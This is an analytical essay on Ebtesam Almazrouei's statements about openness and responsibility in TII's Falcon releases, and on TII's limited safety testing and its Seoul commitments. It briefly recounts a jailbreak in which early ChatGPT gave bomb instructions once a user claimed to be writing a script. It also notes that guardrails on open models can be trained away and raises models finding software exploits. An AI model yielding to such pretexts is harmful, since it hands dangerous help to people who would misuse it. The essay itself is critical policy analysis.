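Almazrouei publicly argued for both wide access to AI and responsible use of it. She doesn't appear to have said that the two might conflict. Many of her statements about Falcon are short quotes in press releases, which communications staff often draft, so her interviews and talks are better evidence of her own views.

### Falcon 40B, May and June 2023

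Almazrouei spoke to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, when TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023. In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner paraphrases her as saying that sharing the weights promotes transparency and accountability and supports further research. TII's parent council was offering free computing power for the best proposals, and Almazrouei expected this to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and health care.

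Almazrouei told Reuters that TII wanted to support uses beyond chatbots, such as engineering and coding. But Faisal Al Bannai, the head of the parent council, answered the question about privacy in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), saying that TII has no access to the data users put into the model because they run it themselves. That answers the privacy question well, but it also means TII can't see misuse.

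She didn't mention risk in her press-release quotes from that month. In the launch release, which CXO Insight Middle East carried, she said that "we defy limitations" with each breakthrough. When TII dropped the royalties on 31 May, she said this "promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society", according to AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023). In the same release, TII wrongly claimed that the Apache license keeps open-source software safe and secure. Apache 2.0 allows use for any purpose and has no safety requirements.

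In June, Almazrouei co-wrote a post for AWS, *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, in which she said, "We believe in democratizing advanced AI technology capabilities." The post calls the training data "curated, safe", but the only safety measure it describes is a profanity filter, which would not remove harmful text that contains no profanity, such as a guide to writing malware.

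### Falcon 180B, September 2023

In the Technology Innovation Institute's launch statement of 6 September, Almazrouei spoke of Falcon 180B's "limitless potential" and said open access would "fuel the innovations of tomorrow". In her quote, she mentioned neither safety nor the new license's restrictions. Al Bannai made a more political case in the same statement, arguing that AI's impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few".

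Six days later, Almazrouei spoke at CogX, a technology festival in London, where she made her fullest remarks on responsibility from this period. In *Humanity can only benefit if AI is open to all*, Davies reports that she thinks AI will bring the most benefit only if all developers have access and can feed their work back into the system. This is again a paraphrase, and the headline is stronger than any of her quotes in the article.

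In the direct quotes, Almazrouei said developers "should be committed to responsible use" while they innovate. She cared most that people develop and deploy AI responsibly and ethically, "while at the same time it should ...". She told builders to be sure that "your heart is committed to safeguarding the AI responsibility". As an example of a benefit, she said AI could cut a search in drug discovery from three years to a few days. The quotes contain no equally specific example of a harm. Davies also reports that openness would go a long way towards solving AI's ethical dilemmas, but attributes this view to "many analysts", not to her.

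Another press release quoted her when AWS began offering Falcon 180B, on 27 September according to *Amazon announces Language Model Falcon180B* (Gad, 2023). In the release, which Zawya carried, she said that science should serve "the greater good" and that "open sourcing this technology" would spread its benefits and ensure transparency. Falcon 180B's license was not open source. AWS, rather than Almazrouei, linked the license to TII's "philosophy of responsible innovation" in the same release.

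### UN work, 2024 to 2026

Almazrouei's later statements are mostly about helping countries use AI. When she became chairperson of the AI for Good Impact Initiative in May 2024, she called for "responsible, inclusive, and sustainable applications of AI", Gulf Today reported. The initiative's planned work includes AI governance, projects and training, and it aimed to raise 20 million Swiss francs a year.

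In July 2026 the ITU announced an AI for Good Lab under the same initiative. According to ITU's *AI ambition to action*, the lab is meant to help developing countries build the policies, skills and infrastructure they need. In a press release, AAP's *The ITU's AI for Good Lab launches to help developing economies* (2026), Almazrouei said AI was "entering its implementation decade". She was still arguing for access, but more practically than she had for Falcon 180B, which was free to download but too expensive for most people to run.

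At a talk in Dubai that Emarat Al Youm reported in November 2026, Almazrouei urged young Emirati women to keep learning and to connect their ambitions to national goals.

### Did she describe a tradeoff?

Almazrouei's reported statements don't describe the possible tradeoff between making a model safer and making it more capable, or the one between sharing a model widely and preventing misuse.

Almazrouei came closest to acknowledging a tradeoff in her CogX remarks, where she used "while at the same time" to at least separate the demands of responsibility and access. She didn't say what a developer should do if the two conflict, but she didn't claim that they never conflict either, so it would also be wrong to cite her as denying a tradeoff. Computer Weekly describes Falcon as reflecting Abu Dhabi's belief that "openness and governance can coexist", which leaves the same question open because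 two aims can coexist and still compete.

### The case for sharing, as a reconstruction

Almazrouei never set out a step-by-step argument for releasing strong models. The following is a reconstruction from her remarks and TII's actions:

1. Wide access to a model brings in more contributors.
2. Their work makes models better and safer.
3. License terms and users' own precautions can keep use responsible.
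4. So developers should share strong models.

At CogX, Almazrouei came close to saying that access brings contributors and that their work improves AI. The claim that it also makes models safer goes further than her remark about accountability. The reliance on license terms comes from what TII did.

Sharing weights attracts outside work, some of it useful. Almazrouei and colleagues cite two outside projects from 2023 that found a way to make models like Falcon handle longer texts with little compute. But Falcon 180B's size kept many people from working on it. Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face pointed out that users could compress the model to a quarter of its memory without hurting its quality. That still leaves 90 GB, more than one 80 GB chip can hold. The license also doesn't require anyone to share improvements, so a company can fine-tune the model and keep the result private.

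The case that openness makes models better is stronger than the case that it makes them safer. Outsiders with the weights can look for flaws that TII missed, and Computer Weekly mentions community testing as a benefit of TII's open releases. Outsiders can also add safety training, but others can use the same access to remove it, and a fix only helps those who install it. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model it runs can change the model for everyone at once, while TII can't change copies people have already downloaded.

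License terms and precautions mostly work on people who already mean well. A hospital will probably test its chatbot and follow the rules, but a fraudster will do neither, and TII has little chance of catching someone who uses the model in private. According to Open Future, some people see use restrictions as a way of "balancing sharing with risk management". TII may also have thought that sharing carries some risk, since it added use rules for its most capable model after releasing the smaller ones without any.

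Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the benefits of sharing outweigh the harm from the remaining misuse. That was plausible for Falcon 180B, which was roughly level with GPT-3.5 on many tests and weaker at programming. But the argument applies equally well to a model that could break into a power grid, so anyone who accepts it still needs a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to share.

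### Mulgrew's warning

Aaron Mulgrew of the cybersecurity company Forcepoint had raised this problem about two weeks before the Falcon 40B release. In Warner's *AI: How scared should you be?* (2023), he said it was "only a matter of time" before open models caught up with GPT-4, and that this would be "a dangerous time". He meant open models in general and Meta's in particular.

Mulgrew was concerned about zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker could prompt an open model repeatedly to find such flaws and write code that exploits them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests and could restrict who used it, but Mulgrew expected open models to lack guardrails.

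Falcon 180B, at least in its base version, fits Mulgrew's description of a model without guardrails, but it hadn't caught up with GPT-4 and was far behind it at programming. His warning is therefore a weak objection to releasing Falcon 180B, but a much stronger one to the general argument for sharing, since later open models were bound to be better.

Guardrails on closed models also fail. In the same article, Seth Dobrin of the Responsible AI Institute recalled that early ChatGPT refused to explain how to build a bomb, then gave instructions when the user claimed to be writing a script. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can respond to such tricks, for instance by retraining the model or blocking the user.

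Ray Johnson, then TII's chief executive, told Warner that it was "becoming increasingly urgent to establish ethical guidelines and regulations" for AI research. Yet neither of the licenses TII gave Falcon 40B that month had an acceptable use policy.

### What safety work the Falcon team did

The Falcon paper has fourteen authors, so it is better evidence of the team's practice than of Almazrouei's personal views. It mainly covers pretraining and leaves alignment, meaning training a model to behave as people want, to "future works". The researchers evaluated their models on 18 language tasks and one programming task, which test the models' capabilities but not how easily they produce harmful output.

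The Falcon team checked the training data for toxicity, using the definition from Perspective API, a tool that scores text for content that is "rude or disrespectful". The data was about as toxic as other common training sets. The paper notes that this definition leaves out social bias and harmfulness. It also says the models will carry stereotypes common on the web, but it doesn't measure how strongly.

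The chat version had more training, but the paper calls TII's chat and instruction models only "lightly tuned" and presents them as demonstrations. The Hugging Face page for Falcon-180B-Chat lists the additional training data as UltraChat, Platypus and Airoboros, which are collections of sample conversations, questions and instructions. None is mainly about refusing harmful requests. The paper suggests using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, to make the models both more helpful and harder to manipulate.

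They "strongly recommend" that anyone deploying Falcon add guardrails and test for bias and harm in their intended use. It makes sense to leave some of this to deployers, because a bank's chatbot and a tool for crime novelists need different tests, and TII couldn't have anticipated every use. But some dangers, such as help with malware, are much the same whatever the product. TII could have tested for those once, before release, when the results could still inform the decision to release, instead of relying on every deployer to do it.

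At CogX, Almazrouei called for responsibility in both developing and deploying AI. TII fell short of that because it left most of the safety work to other people, though it documented the model's limits fairly honestly.

### TII's commitments in Seoul

In May 2024, TII and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, explaining which severe risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't do so for a model, it would not develop or release that model, a limit that the argument for sharing does not include.

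METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. G42, also based in Abu Dhabi, was one of them, but TII was not. It is unclear whether TII has published one since. A framework would show how TII decides that a model is safe enough to share. TII could argue that it has little to report, because the commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its later Falcon models have been much smaller than Falcon 180B.

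### How TII could have measured a tradeoff

A developer can measure a tradeoff between capability and safety by training two versions of a model, one with material about cyberattacks and one without, and giving both the same tests.

Suppose that removing the material cut the score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. That would be a small loss of capability but also only a small gain in safety, because a model that scores 80% could still help an attacker a great deal. The developer would also have to check whether the model had become worse at useful work, such as finding flaws in order to fix them.

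TII published no comparison like this for Falcon 180B. It couldn't afford to train the full model more than once, but it compared mixes of training data on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Those models were far too weak to reveal much about hacking. The team could have used them to test whether stricter data filtering reduced bias or abusive output, and how much it hurt performance, but used them to look for better scores.

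Removing dangerous material from the training data also has an advantage over a license, because it affects people who ignore the rules. But once the weights are public, someone with enough data and computing power can undo the removal by training the model on what the developer left out.
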